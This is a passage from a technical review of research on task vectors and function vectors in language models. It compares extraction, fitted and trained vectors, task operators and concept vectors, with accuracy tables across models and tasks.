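The single task vector had almost no effect. The subtask vectors had a large effect on every token, but the results for keys are weaker evidence than those for values. The word after the opening bracket is "color" in every record, so the state at that point in the demonstration may already contain the next word. Inserting that state could produce the right answer by copying, which is the problem that dummy queries are meant to prevent. The values (colours, cities and models) differ between records, so the rise from 0.02 to 0.61 for colours is more convincing.

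Tikhonov and colleagues consider two reasons a single vector might fail. It might contain the whole task but with too much noise, or part of the task might be stored elsewhere. They favour the second. The JSON results show that useful information exists at later positions, which fits the finding in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that only states at certain tokens can restore performance. But they don't rule out noise at the arrow. The comparison is also uneven, because each subtask vector goes in where the model predicts the next token, while the ordinary vector goes in only at the start.

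### One contribution from each demonstration

None of these experiments separates the demonstrations' contributions to the vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* does this for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers define a function vector for an individual prompt, v, as the sum of the selected heads' outputs at the last position. To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, they block the last position's attention to all the others and record the resulting vector, v_i. They then fit weights that best reconstruct the full vector:

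v ≈ w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + … + w_nv_n

All prompts in a batch share the same weights, so a demonstration's weight depends on its position in the prompt, not on its content. Even so, the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual vectors is at least 0.925, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The fit explains at least 87.5% of the variation on average. The reconstructed vector also retains most of the actual vector's accuracy when inserted into bare queries, so the part that the sum misses is mostly unimportant for the task.

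This is good evidence for the first half of Dong and colleagues' conjecture, that the vector is a combination of the demonstrations. The vector is close to a sum, but how much each demonstration adds depends on what the others contain. The effect appeared in prompts where two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For instance, "put → put" could show the past tense or simple copying, while "go → went" rules out copying. In one test with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the function-vector heads gave the clear ones 32% of their attention when the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other and 61% when they could.

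The results give less support to the second half of the conjecture, that the vector then acts as a single demonstration with a rank-one matrix. In the linear model, attention to a demonstration depends on how similar its input is to the query. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that function-vector heads instead favour demonstrations that make the task clear, and it proposes a different theoretical model with softmax attention and nonlinear layers. The summed terms also differ, because Dong and colleagues' sum blends the inputs and outputs themselves, while each v_i is closer to a description of the task that one demonstration suggests. Summing the v_i does not limit the later layers to a rank-one matrix.

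A sum of task descriptions could explain the bijection results without the proof. In a letter-case mixture, "a → A" would contribute a signal for upper case and "B → b" a signal for lower case. Their sum would lie between the two, as Xiong and colleagues found for prompts that mix tasks, and wouldn't specify which inputs need which operation. For antonyms, "happy → sad" and "sad → happy" show the same relation, so their signals would reinforce each other, as would the signals from copying examples. This explanation accounts for both exceptions without requiring antonyms to have opposite vectors.

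The sum can't fully explain what the model does when the demonstrations are present, since the model then gets every letter-case query right. The query may change which demonstrations the heads use. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations with unrelated ones disrupted the heads' preference for clear examples more than replacing the query did. The main exception was capitalisation, where replacing the query was more disruptive. If the query has a similar effect in letter-case mixtures, an upper-case query could lead the heads to use demonstrations like "B → b", and a lower-case query could lead them to use demonstrations like "a → A". A vector extracted with one dummy query would preserve only one of these choices.

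## Several vectors, vectors across layers and trained vectors

Researchers have tried to recover more of the few-shot accuracy than a single extracted vector does by inserting several vectors, intervening at every layer, or training a vector instead of extracting one. Many of these methods do much better than the original task vectors and function vectors, but some also use labelled examples in a new way.

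An extracted vector contains only what the model computed while it processed the demonstrations. An optimiser adjusts a fitted vector until the model does well on labelled examples, so the vector may contain information that the model would never produce by reading those examples in a prompt. Accuracy with an extracted vector therefore shows how much of the demonstrations' effect a vector can carry, while accuracy with a fitted vector shows how well the model can do with the best vector an optimiser can find.

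### Several vectors in a few-shot prompt

Dong and colleagues tried inserting several vectors because they believe each one acts like a single demonstration, which limits it to a rank-one mapping. Their method needs a prompt that already contains demonstrations. A prompt with four demonstrations and a query has five arrows. They extract five task vectors from five other prompts with ten demonstrations each, then replace the hidden state at each arrow with one of these vectors.

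The table gives their results for Llama 13B, in per cent.

| Kind of task | Four demonstrations | With one vector | With five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Algorithmic | 88.1 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Translation | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| Linguistic | 88.9 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Bijection | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Average | 81.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

One vector at the final arrow raises the average by 3.1 points, and the other four vectors add only 1.0 more. Even this gain may partly come from extra data, since the five vectors use up to 50 demonstrations that are not in the prompt.

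This method keeps the demonstrations in the prompt, so its results don't show how much of their effect a vector can replace. Inserting a single vector into queries without demonstrations gives an average accuracy of 72.3% on the same tasks, compared with 10.3% without the vector. That is about as good as two demonstrations (72.9%) but well below four (81.5%), even though the vector comes from a prompt with ten.

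*DeCoVec* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses "task vector" for a different method, which keeps the demonstrations in the prompt. The method computes the difference between the model's next-token scores with and without demonstrations, then adds a multiple of that difference to the scores from a few-shot prompt. This changes only the output scores, not the hidden states, so it is a way of choosing tokens and does not replace demonstrations.

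### Task operators

In their 2026 work on task operators, Xiong and colleagues remove the demonstrations and come much closer to few-shot accuracy without training anything. Their method relies on an exact identity for attention heads. In a few-shot prompt, each head divides its attention between the demonstrations and the rest of the text. Let w be the fraction that goes to the rest. Let u′ be the output the head would have if it ignored the demonstrations and spread all its attention over the rest, and let b be the contribution from the demonstrations. The head's actual output is:

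u = w u′ + b

For example, if a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, its output is 0.3u′ + b. The demonstrations therefore add information and scale down what the head gets from the query. A function vector only adds to the hidden state, while a task operator reproduces both effects.

Xiong and colleagues record w and b for every head, from eight demonstrations and 32 queries whose answers they don't use. They average the values over the queries, separately for the fixed words of the template, the content of the query and the tokens of the answer. They then apply these averages when the model processes new queries without demonstrations. w and b stay the same across new queries, but w multiplies the head's output for the current query, so the resulting change depends on the query.

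The next table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracies in per cent. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations | Recovered share, task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 0.98 |
| Reversal | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 | 0.90 |
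| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 0.62 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 0.89 |

The task operator beats both older methods on every task in the table, by the widest margin on reversal. The exact shares of few-shot accuracy recovered are less certain. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with five different samples of demonstrations, the operator's accuracy averaged 29.5% rather than 33.3%.

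It's also unclear what the operator recovers on the mathematics problems. The zero-shot prompts already contain the question and ask the model to think step by step, so the task is clear without demonstrations. Some of the gap may come from how the model presents its final answer. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scores 58.8% on GSM8K and the smaller Qwen3-4B scores 74.5%, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only mathematical ability.

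Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of the operator in Qwen3-4B. When they intervened only at the template's fixed words, the full operator scored 67.2% on translation, but the scaling alone and the addition alone both scored 0%. They conclude that the operator needs both parts. Addition can still work by itself in a different method. On converting text to upper case, a function vector, which only adds, scored 94.5% in the same model, while the operator's additive part scored 0%.

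For some tasks, which positions the intervention acts on matters more than its form. On reversal, the full operator scores 7.8% when applied only to the template's words and 39.1% when also applied to the query and the answer, close to the 43.8% scored with demonstrations. This agrees with Tikhonov and colleagues' finding that different positions in a structured answer carry different parts of the task.

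### A linear map fitted to few-shot states

A good task vector should arguably reproduce the model's whole probability distribution over answers, and not just its top choice. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turn this idea into a measure of quality:

mismatch = the average over queries of KL(P_few-shot ‖ P_vector)

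Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers extracted vectors from 20 sets of demonstrations for each of four existing methods. Lower KL divergence usually went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

There is no formula for the vector that minimises this mismatch, so Kwon and colleagues minimise the squared distance between hidden states after the last layer. They prove that the mismatch is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared distance. Write h_0(x) for the model's final hidden state on the query x alone, and h_k(x) for its final state when k demonstrations come first. Their method, Linear Task Vector, finds the matrix W that minimises:

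the sum over x of |h_k(x) − h_0(x) − W h_0(x)|² + λ|W|²

The second term discourages large entries in W. Fitting W this way is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient descent. For a new query, the experimenter adds the vector W h_0(x) to the final hidden state, so the vector changes with the query while W stays fixed.

Kwon and colleagues use 30 demonstrations and 256 other queries without labels. The optimiser's targets are the model's own few-shot states, so correct labels can affect W only through the demonstrations.

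They tested the method on eight text-classification tasks, including identifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and detecting hate speech. The model had to choose from the permitted labels, so answers in the wrong form could not lower its accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | Linear Task Vector | 30 demonstrations | Recovered share, Linear Task Vector |
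|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 66.8 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 0.62 |

The linear map is a large improvement over the ordinary task vector, which recovers 0.43 of the gain in Llama 2 13B and 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Hendel and colleagues' task vectors rely on later layers to apply them to the query, while Linear Task Vector acts after the last layer.

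A short calculation shows what the map does. To score a label c, the model multiplies its final hidden state by an output vector w_c. With the map, the score is:

w_c · (h_0 + W h_0) = ((I + W)ᵀ w_c) · h_0

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The right-hand side is a linear classifier applied to the zero-shot state, with a new set of weights for each label. The method is therefore equivalent to fitting a classifier to the model's few-shot answers. Its accuracy shows that the zero-shot state contains much of the information needed to separate the classes, but not that the model condenses the demonstrations into one vector.

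### Four coefficients in every layer

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, use far fewer fitted numbers but fit them to correct labels. They run the model on each demonstration separately and record the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP at the last token in every layer. Averaging over the demonstrations gives two vectors for each layer, ā for attention and m̄ for the MLP. When the model processes a new query, the experimenter mixes these averages with the query's own outputs, a and m, at every position:

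h_l = h_(l−1) + (λ_a ā + β_a a) + (λ_m m̄ + β_m m)

Setting both λ values to 0 and both β values to 1 gives the ordinary zero-shot run. Each layer has four coefficients, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 128. Li and colleagues fit them by gradient descent on the demonstrations, usually five examples per class. The fitting takes a minute or two and uses no other labelled data.

On nine classification tasks, Llama 2 7B has an average accuracy of 58.1% zero-shot, 66.2% with a task vector, 75.1% with the fitted method and 76.4% with demonstrations in the prompt. The fitted method recovers 93% of the gain from demonstrations, and the task vector recovers 44%.

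That figure depends heavily on one task, Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The model scores 51.4% on Subj zero-shot, 52.6% with demonstrations and 73.8% with the fitted method. Without Subj, the share recovered falls from 0.93 across nine tasks to 0.80 across eight. Because demonstrations in the prompt barely help on Subj, the fitted method's extra 21 points must come from using the same examples to fit the coefficients.

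Li and colleagues also tried shuffling the labels. Random labels made little difference when they were used only to create the vectors, but using them during the fitting made the method fail. The information about the correct mapping seems to come mainly from the 128 coefficients. The vectors still matter, because replacing them with random noise reduced average accuracy to 34.6%, well below the zero-shot score.

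Results without fitting support this. Kwon and colleagues used the method with fixed default coefficients in Llama 2 13B and got 60.4% accuracy, only about one point above zero-shot. Their demonstrations and model were different, and the defaults may suit that model badly, but the share recovered, 0.05, is far below 0.93.

Intervening at every layer also helps. When Li and colleagues restricted the method to the first third of the layers, accuracy was 58.2%, no better than zero-shot. The middle and last thirds each gave about 64%, compared with 75.1% for all layers. Intervening at all layers, but only at the last position, gave 66.8%. So the number of layers and the number of positions both contribute, although each restriction also changes what the coefficients can fit.

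### Training the whole vector

It's possible to skip extraction altogether. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, start with a vector θ, add it to a hidden state in the model, and use gradient descent to minimise:

−log p(y | x, θ)

Here x is a query without demonstrations and y is the correct answer. Training changes only θ, and the model's weights stay fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, θ consists of 4,096 numbers.

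They tested these trained vectors on seven tasks: naming capital cities, giving a word's first letter in upper case, giving antonyms, and four kinds of text classification. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for different ways of inserting the vectors into queries without demonstrations.

| Where the vectors go | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
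| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |

With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the model scores slightly below 80%, so a single trained vector does better. Yang and colleagues report that the trained vector beat extracted vectors at every layer they tried. Comparing them only at layer 16 could have been unfair to extracted vectors, whose accuracy depends strongly on the choice of layer.

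A trained vector of 4,096 numbers, in the right place, is enough for few-shot accuracy on these tasks. When an extracted vector does worse, the model may never form the right vector at that position, or the extraction may miss part of it, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that one vector is too small.

More vectors don't always help. Accuracy falls to 51.4% when about 40 vectors are trained, at five positions in every fourth layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that so many vectors overfit on the simplest tasks, such as naming capitals, meaning they do well on the training examples but don't capture a rule that works for new ones.

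Trained vectors also keep more of their effect in late layers, where extracted vectors mostly stop working. To explain this, Yang and colleagues studied how the rest of the model transforms the vector in a sentiment task. At most layers, a single matrix could approximate the combined effect of the remaining layers on the vector, even though those layers contain many nonlinear steps. For early vectors, this matrix mainly rotates the vector towards the output vectors of the task's labels. A late trained vector already points roughly in that direction, so it needs little further processing. Late extracted vectors may fail because too few layers remain to process them.

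Training a vector is much like ordinary fine-tuning, because both adjust numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels, though training a vector leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the weights. On classifying film reviews, a trained vector scored 92.9% with 4,096 trainable numbers, while LoRA scored 91.6% with 8,192.

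### Training a model to form a task vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* extends fitting to all the model's weights, training them so that a task vector forms at a chosen layer. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, each prompt has its own hidden set of weights w, and the model must use earlier input-output pairs to predict w · x for a new input x.

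The training loss has two parts, which the researchers add together for every number of demonstrations i:

loss = error on the next query, given i demonstrations + error on a separate query, given only τ_i

τ_i is the hidden state at a chosen layer after i demonstrations. The model processes the separate query without demonstrations, but with τ_i inserted. The second part of the loss, which the researchers call the task vector prompting loss, therefore rewards the model for putting everything it needs to know about the task into one hidden state.

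Task vectors sometimes form without this extra loss. In a three-layer model with ordinary training, inserting the extracted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. But in an eight-layer model, the vector did little better than guessing. With the extra loss, the vector performed nearly as well as the demonstrations if the researchers chose a middle or late layer.

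The eight-layer models performed about equally well with demonstrations, whether or not their training included the extra loss. A model can therefore learn from demonstrations without representing the task in one place. The researchers suggest that deeper models spread the information over several layers or solve the problem more directly.

The extra loss also made some models more robust. For example, in a task with whole numbers, the models performed better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. The method might therefore be useful for designing new models, but it can't show whether an existing language model uses task vectors, because the training creates them.

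### How much a fitted vector could store

The methods differ greatly in how many numbers they fit and what they fit them to. The table includes the version of LoRA that Li and colleagues used for comparison.

| Method and model | Numbers fitted | Examples used | Target of the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit In-Context Learning, Llama 2 7B | 128 | Usually 5 labelled examples per class | Correct labels |
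| Trained vector, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | Labelled training queries | Correct labels |
| LoRA, Llama 2 7B | 4.2 million | Usually 5 labelled examples per class | Correct labels |
| Linear Task Vector, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 million | 30 labelled demonstrations and 256 unlabelled queries | The model's few-shot states |

Fitting more parameters doesn't necessarily give higher accuracy. With a few examples per class, LoRA averaged 73.2% on Li and colleagues' nine tasks, slightly below the 75.1% they got with 128 coefficients. The number of labels also limits how much can be learned from them. A two-class task with five examples per class has ten binary labels, which provide at most ten bits of information. That is enough to indicate which label goes with which kind of text, but far too little to learn anything like a vocabulary.

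The labels can carry much more information when the answers are words. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 17 bits, and 200 single-token answers would take about 3,400 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,500 bits, so it is large enough in principle to store a list of answers. Using the list would be harder, because the same vector goes into every query and the later layers would have to find the right entry.

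Whether stored answers could raise the test score depends on the task. A vector that stored only the training countries' capitals would not help with test countries outside the training set. But when the task is to give a word's first letter in upper case, there are only 26 possible answers, and a modest training set could include them all. A fitted vector could then learn the whole mapping from the labels and do well on new words.

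Fitted methods also keep improving with more labelled data. Li and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy levelled off at around five examples, while their fitted method could use hundreds or thousands and surpass it. Xiong and colleagues tested Adaptive Task Vectors, which trains a small language model to produce a vector for each query. Its translation accuracy in Qwen3-4B rose from 10.2% with 8 training examples to 25.0% with 32 and 48.4% with 128. The task operator, which extracts its values from only eight demonstrations, scored 67.2%. With so little data, a trained method can do much worse than one that extracts values the model has already computed.

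Transferring a fitted map between models provides the clearest evidence that such a map can bring in outside information. Kwon and colleagues adapted Linear Task Vector so that a map obtained from Qwen2.5-72B could work in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 83.5% with its own demonstrations to 92.7% with the transferred map on sorting descriptions into 14 topics, and from 76.0% to 90.2% on Subj. The larger model was better than the smaller one at both tasks when they had demonstrations. It was worse at classifying questions, and using its map on that task instead of the smaller model's own map reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

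## What a function vector encodes: a task, a prompt format or a set of likely answers

With a function vector, GPT-J names the right capital for 83% of countries, but this score doesn't show what the vector represents. The vector might specify the task, or it might only make the names of capitals more probable, while the model's other computations determine which one best fits the country in the prompt. It might also carry details of the prompts it came from, or specify a different task that has some of the same answers. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have decoded the vectors into words, inserted them at other layers and in other kinds of prompt, and examined both right and wrong answers.

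### Words that fit the task

Todd and colleagues looked for likely answers in the vector itself by decoding it into tokens with the model's final step, as Hendel and colleagues had done with task vectors. In GPT-J, the five most probable tokens for the capitals vector are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector for plurals gives nouns such as "cards" and "helmets", and the one for the past tense gives verbs such as "received". However, the vector for translating into French gives fragments such as "masc" and "embr", and the antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest opposition but would rarely be correct answers.

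These words may be left over from the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues point out that if a vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, it includes a blend of their outputs, so decoding it should give words of the same kind. Adler and colleagues examined the GPT-2 head that decodes best to capitals. Capitals that had appeared as answers in the prompts have a median rank of 9 among about 50,000 tokens, compared with 34 for capitals that had not and about 21,000 for unrelated words. The head's output therefore ranks capitals in general highly, and those in the prompts slightly higher.

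Adler and colleagues report no preference in Gemma-2 for answers from the prompts. The past-tense results clearly support this, since new answers rank higher than the ones in the prompts. The evidence is less clear for capitals, where the median ranks are 23 for answers in the prompts and 89 for capitals outside the task.

Decoding shows that some vectors contain likely answers, but it doesn't show that the vectors work by making those answers more probable. Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think the vectors do more than that.

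**Tasks that go in cycles.** As the antonym proof showed, no fixed offset can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". The same argument applies to any task that eventually returns to its starting word. If adding v to a word's vector w gives the next word in a cycle of n words, then n additions lead back to w:

w + nv = w

nv = 0, so v = 0

Antonyms form a cycle of two words, and days of the week form a cycle of seven. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J outputs "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". With the "previous item" vector, it outputs "Saturday", "November" and "y" for the same inputs. Without a vector, it repeats the input in all three cases.

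The proof rules out an offset that moves one word to another, but the likely-answers reading doesn't require one. The vector could instead add a boost b(y) to s(x, y), the score that the model gives to answer y after the bare query x. This boost depends on the answer but not on the query. Boosting all capitals could work well, because "Cairo" probably already scores higher than "Paris" after "Egypt", so the boost only has to lift capitals above words like "Africa".

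A short extension of the argument shows why this is harder for antonyms. If the model is to prefer each antonym to a repetition of the query, two conditions must hold:

b(small) − b(big) > s(big, big) − s(big, small)

b(big) − b(small) > s(small, small) − s(small, big)

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so the right-hand sides must add up to less than zero. On balance, the model must therefore already score the antonym higher than a repeat of the query. If GPT-J tends to repeat adjectives as it does days and months, no fixed boost can make it give antonyms in both directions.

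**Vectors with the same decoded words.** To test the role of the decoded words, Todd and colleagues then used an optimiser to find a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities as the original for its 100 most probable tokens, and inserted it into bare queries. They also made a version that matches all 50,000 or so tokens.

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
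|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

When the new vector matches the original's top 100 decoded tokens, accuracy on antonyms, capitalisation and French falls to about 5%, roughly GPT-J's average on bare queries without any vector. The most probable decoded words therefore explain almost none of the effect on these tasks. But the new vector keeps 70% of the original accuracy on capitals and half on plurals, so likely answers may explain much of the effect on those two tasks.

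The better results from matching every token are weak evidence that the vector works through likely answers. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so matching 50,000 probabilities nearly determines the vector, including any part unrelated to likely answers. It's unclear why matching every token does worse than matching the top 100 on the capitals task, but both results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 19 points.

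Later work confirms that a vector can be effective without decoding to likely answers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each vector was the average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them, rather than a sum of selected heads' outputs. Even when a vector gave more than 90% accuracy, the 50 most probable tokens decoded from it were mostly unrelated to the task. On average across tasks, no more than 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for any query.

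Decoding a function vector directly may also miss what it contributes after the model processes it further. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that passing a vector through two of the model's layers before decoding gives either likely answers or words that describe the relation. After fine-tuning, the vector for plurals decoded to the word "plural".

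**Insertion in late layers.** The third argument is that function vectors fail when inserted in late layers, where a direct boost to certain words should still work. Accuracy falls to near zero, most sharply in the largest models. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear processing in the middle layers, which carry out the task.

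This test is less conclusive than it looks, because the vector might also fail in late layers if it's too weak to overcome an answer the model has already computed. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* that this is one reason task vectors, which replace the hidden state, work better in late layers than function vectors, which only add to it. In their experiments on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, task vectors in late layers were very effective at making the model pick out the negation word in a sentence.

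However, the answer to that task is always "not", "no" or "n't". A late hidden state from one prompt could already specify "not", and copying it into another prompt would often give the right answer. So the result doesn't show that a late task vector represents the task.

A better test for a fixed boost is to check which answers become more probable for a particular query. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to a query about South Africa, the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, making it about 110 times as probable. The log probability of "London" rose by only 1.3, a less than fourfold increase in probability, although "London" is one of the vector's top decoded words. The vector's effect on an answer therefore depends on the query, even on the task that best fits the idea that the vector encodes a set of likely answers.

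For South Africa, the other large increases were for the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. For Syria, the large increases included Raqqa and Aleppo as well as Damascus. The vector may therefore encode something closer to "a city in this country", and the model may often name the capital because it was already more likely to name well-known cities.

The idea that a function vector encodes a set of likely answers is therefore partly right for capital cities and perhaps plurals, provided that the model combines the category with the query. It is wrong for antonyms and capitalisation, and also for French, at least judging by the top decoded words. The past-tense comparison is not very informative because the original vector is only 19.7% accurate on that task.

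### The format of the prompt

Function vectors come from prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. If they encoded only this layout, they would not help in other layouts. Todd and colleagues inserted GPT-J's vectors into queries without examples, using 20 other templates such as "input: … output: …" and "x: … f(x): …". Average accuracy on the six main tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, a gain of 33.8 points, compared with 52.0 points in the original layout. About two thirds of the gain carried over, although the results varied widely (standard deviation 16.7 points).

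The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. This table gives GPT-J's accuracy with the vector on three sentence beginnings, where x stands for the query word.

| Task | The word "x", means | When I think of x, I usually | The word x can be understood as a synonym for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 55.2% | 61.1% | 52.7% |
| Capitalise a word | 94.3% | 76.1% | 81.5% |
| English to French | 51.2% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
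| Present to past | 49.3% | 16.1% | 57.2% |
| Singular to plural | 82.9% | 36.0% | 77.0% |

Without a vector, GPT-J never scores above 12.5% on these prompts. The second sentence gives the lowest scores on four of the five tasks, perhaps because "I usually" needs a verb before the answer and the scoring covers only the first five tokens.

The correct completion of the third sentence is a synonym, but with the antonym vector the model gives an antonym more than half the time. For example, it completes the sentence about "injure" with "heal". The vector can therefore override the meaning of the surrounding text, which would be surprising if the vector encoded only the layout of the original prompts.

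The completions also suggest that a vector can encode more than the demonstrated task. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translates the query word and then continues the sentence in French, although the demonstrations contained only single words. Inserting the vector at every new token may have encouraged this. But translating one word doesn't require continuing in French, so part of the vector probably encodes the output language.

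Nadaf tested eight prompt templates for each task. In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both in the template they came from and in the other seven. For translation into Spanish, accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. This test was easier than one with bare queries, because every template contained a word that identified the task, as in "The opposite of x is". The results show that the vectors still help when the wording changes, but they don't show that the vectors alone can specify the task in a new format.

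*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that effective function vectors, like task vectors, tend to appear only at the colon before an answer. The researchers couldn't get function vectors to work on bare queries in Google's Gemma 3 models. Because the model is about to answer at the colon, the head outputs there might include a signal to start an answer as well as information about the task.

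### Function vectors and concept vectors

The 20 templates all consist of an input followed by a free-form answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares formats that differ more, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The researchers chose seven concepts, such as antonyms and the link between a cause and its effect. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each of three formats (open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice in English), for a total of 1,050 prompts.

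Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same kind of question had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers asked for words instead of letters in the multiple-choice prompts, so the letter answers alone don't explain the difference.

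They then looked for attention heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format, using representational similarity analysis (RSA):

1. For each head, they calculate the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts.
2. They make a second table with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept, whatever the formats, and a 0 for every other pair.
3. They calculate the rank correlation between the two tables. A high score means that the head's outputs are more alike when the concept is the same.

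A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads. The method scores heads without measuring their effect on the model's answer, whereas the causal test for function-vector heads measures only that effect. This may be why the two methods select such different heads.

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts with three demonstrations of one concept, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without a vector, the model usually translates the query. The next table shows which tokens become much more probable after the query "salty" when the researchers add a vector for antonyms to Llama 3.1 70B. Increases are in percentage points.

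| Format the vector came from | With function vector | With concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from English prompts has the largest effect when the formats match. The vector from French prompts favours the beginnings of French antonyms such as "sucré" and "doux", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts favours a bracket like those around the answer letters. The concept vectors favour "sweet" in all three cases. When the researchers changed the ambiguous prompts to Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts favoured the Spanish antonym, so these vectors do not seem to determine the answer's language.

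Across concepts, function vectors raise the probability of the right answer more than concept vectors do when the formats match. Concept vectors also have very little effect on bare queries. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they can't replace the demonstrations. The accuracy that function vectors recover on bare queries therefore comes mainly from heads whose outputs mix the task with the format.

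This is compatible with Todd and colleagues' results on the 20 templates. They showed that a vector taken from one format works in similar ones, while *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares vectors from formats that require different kinds of answer. That paper describes function vectors as representing, for example, "antonym in multiple-choice format". Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations rely on mostly different heads, which also suggests that one task can have several representations.

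But nearly orthogonal vectors can still share information about the task. Suppose one vector is (10, 0, 1) and another is (0, 10, 1), where the first two numbers represent the formats and the third represents the task. Their cosine similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01, even though their task parts are identical. Near-orthogonality shows only that the format part is large compared with anything the vectors share.

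The researchers' own results suggest that part of the vector is shared across prompt formats. When they moved the outputs of single heads from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with uninformative demonstrations, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. Task information transferred less well in the other direction, where moving head outputs from English open-ended prompts to multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by at most 0.02. In the ambiguous prompts, they multiplied the vectors by 10 for Llama 3.1 70B, which would also amplify the format part and might explain why the bracket became so probable.

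### Vectors for a neighbouring task

A vector can raise accuracy and still encode the wrong task. A 2026 forum post describes an example from an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, in which the task is to move a month forward by k places. For k = 3, the demonstrations might be "March → June, April → July". The experimenters made a vector for each k from 0 to 11 by averaging the outputs of causally important heads, and repeated this with demonstrations from six different sets of months.

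The vectors passed three common checks:

- **The model can do the task from demonstrations.** Few-shot accuracy was well above the 0.08 on bare queries for every shift, including on months that did not appear in the demonstrations.
- **The vectors are stable.** Vectors from two separate halves of the extraction prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
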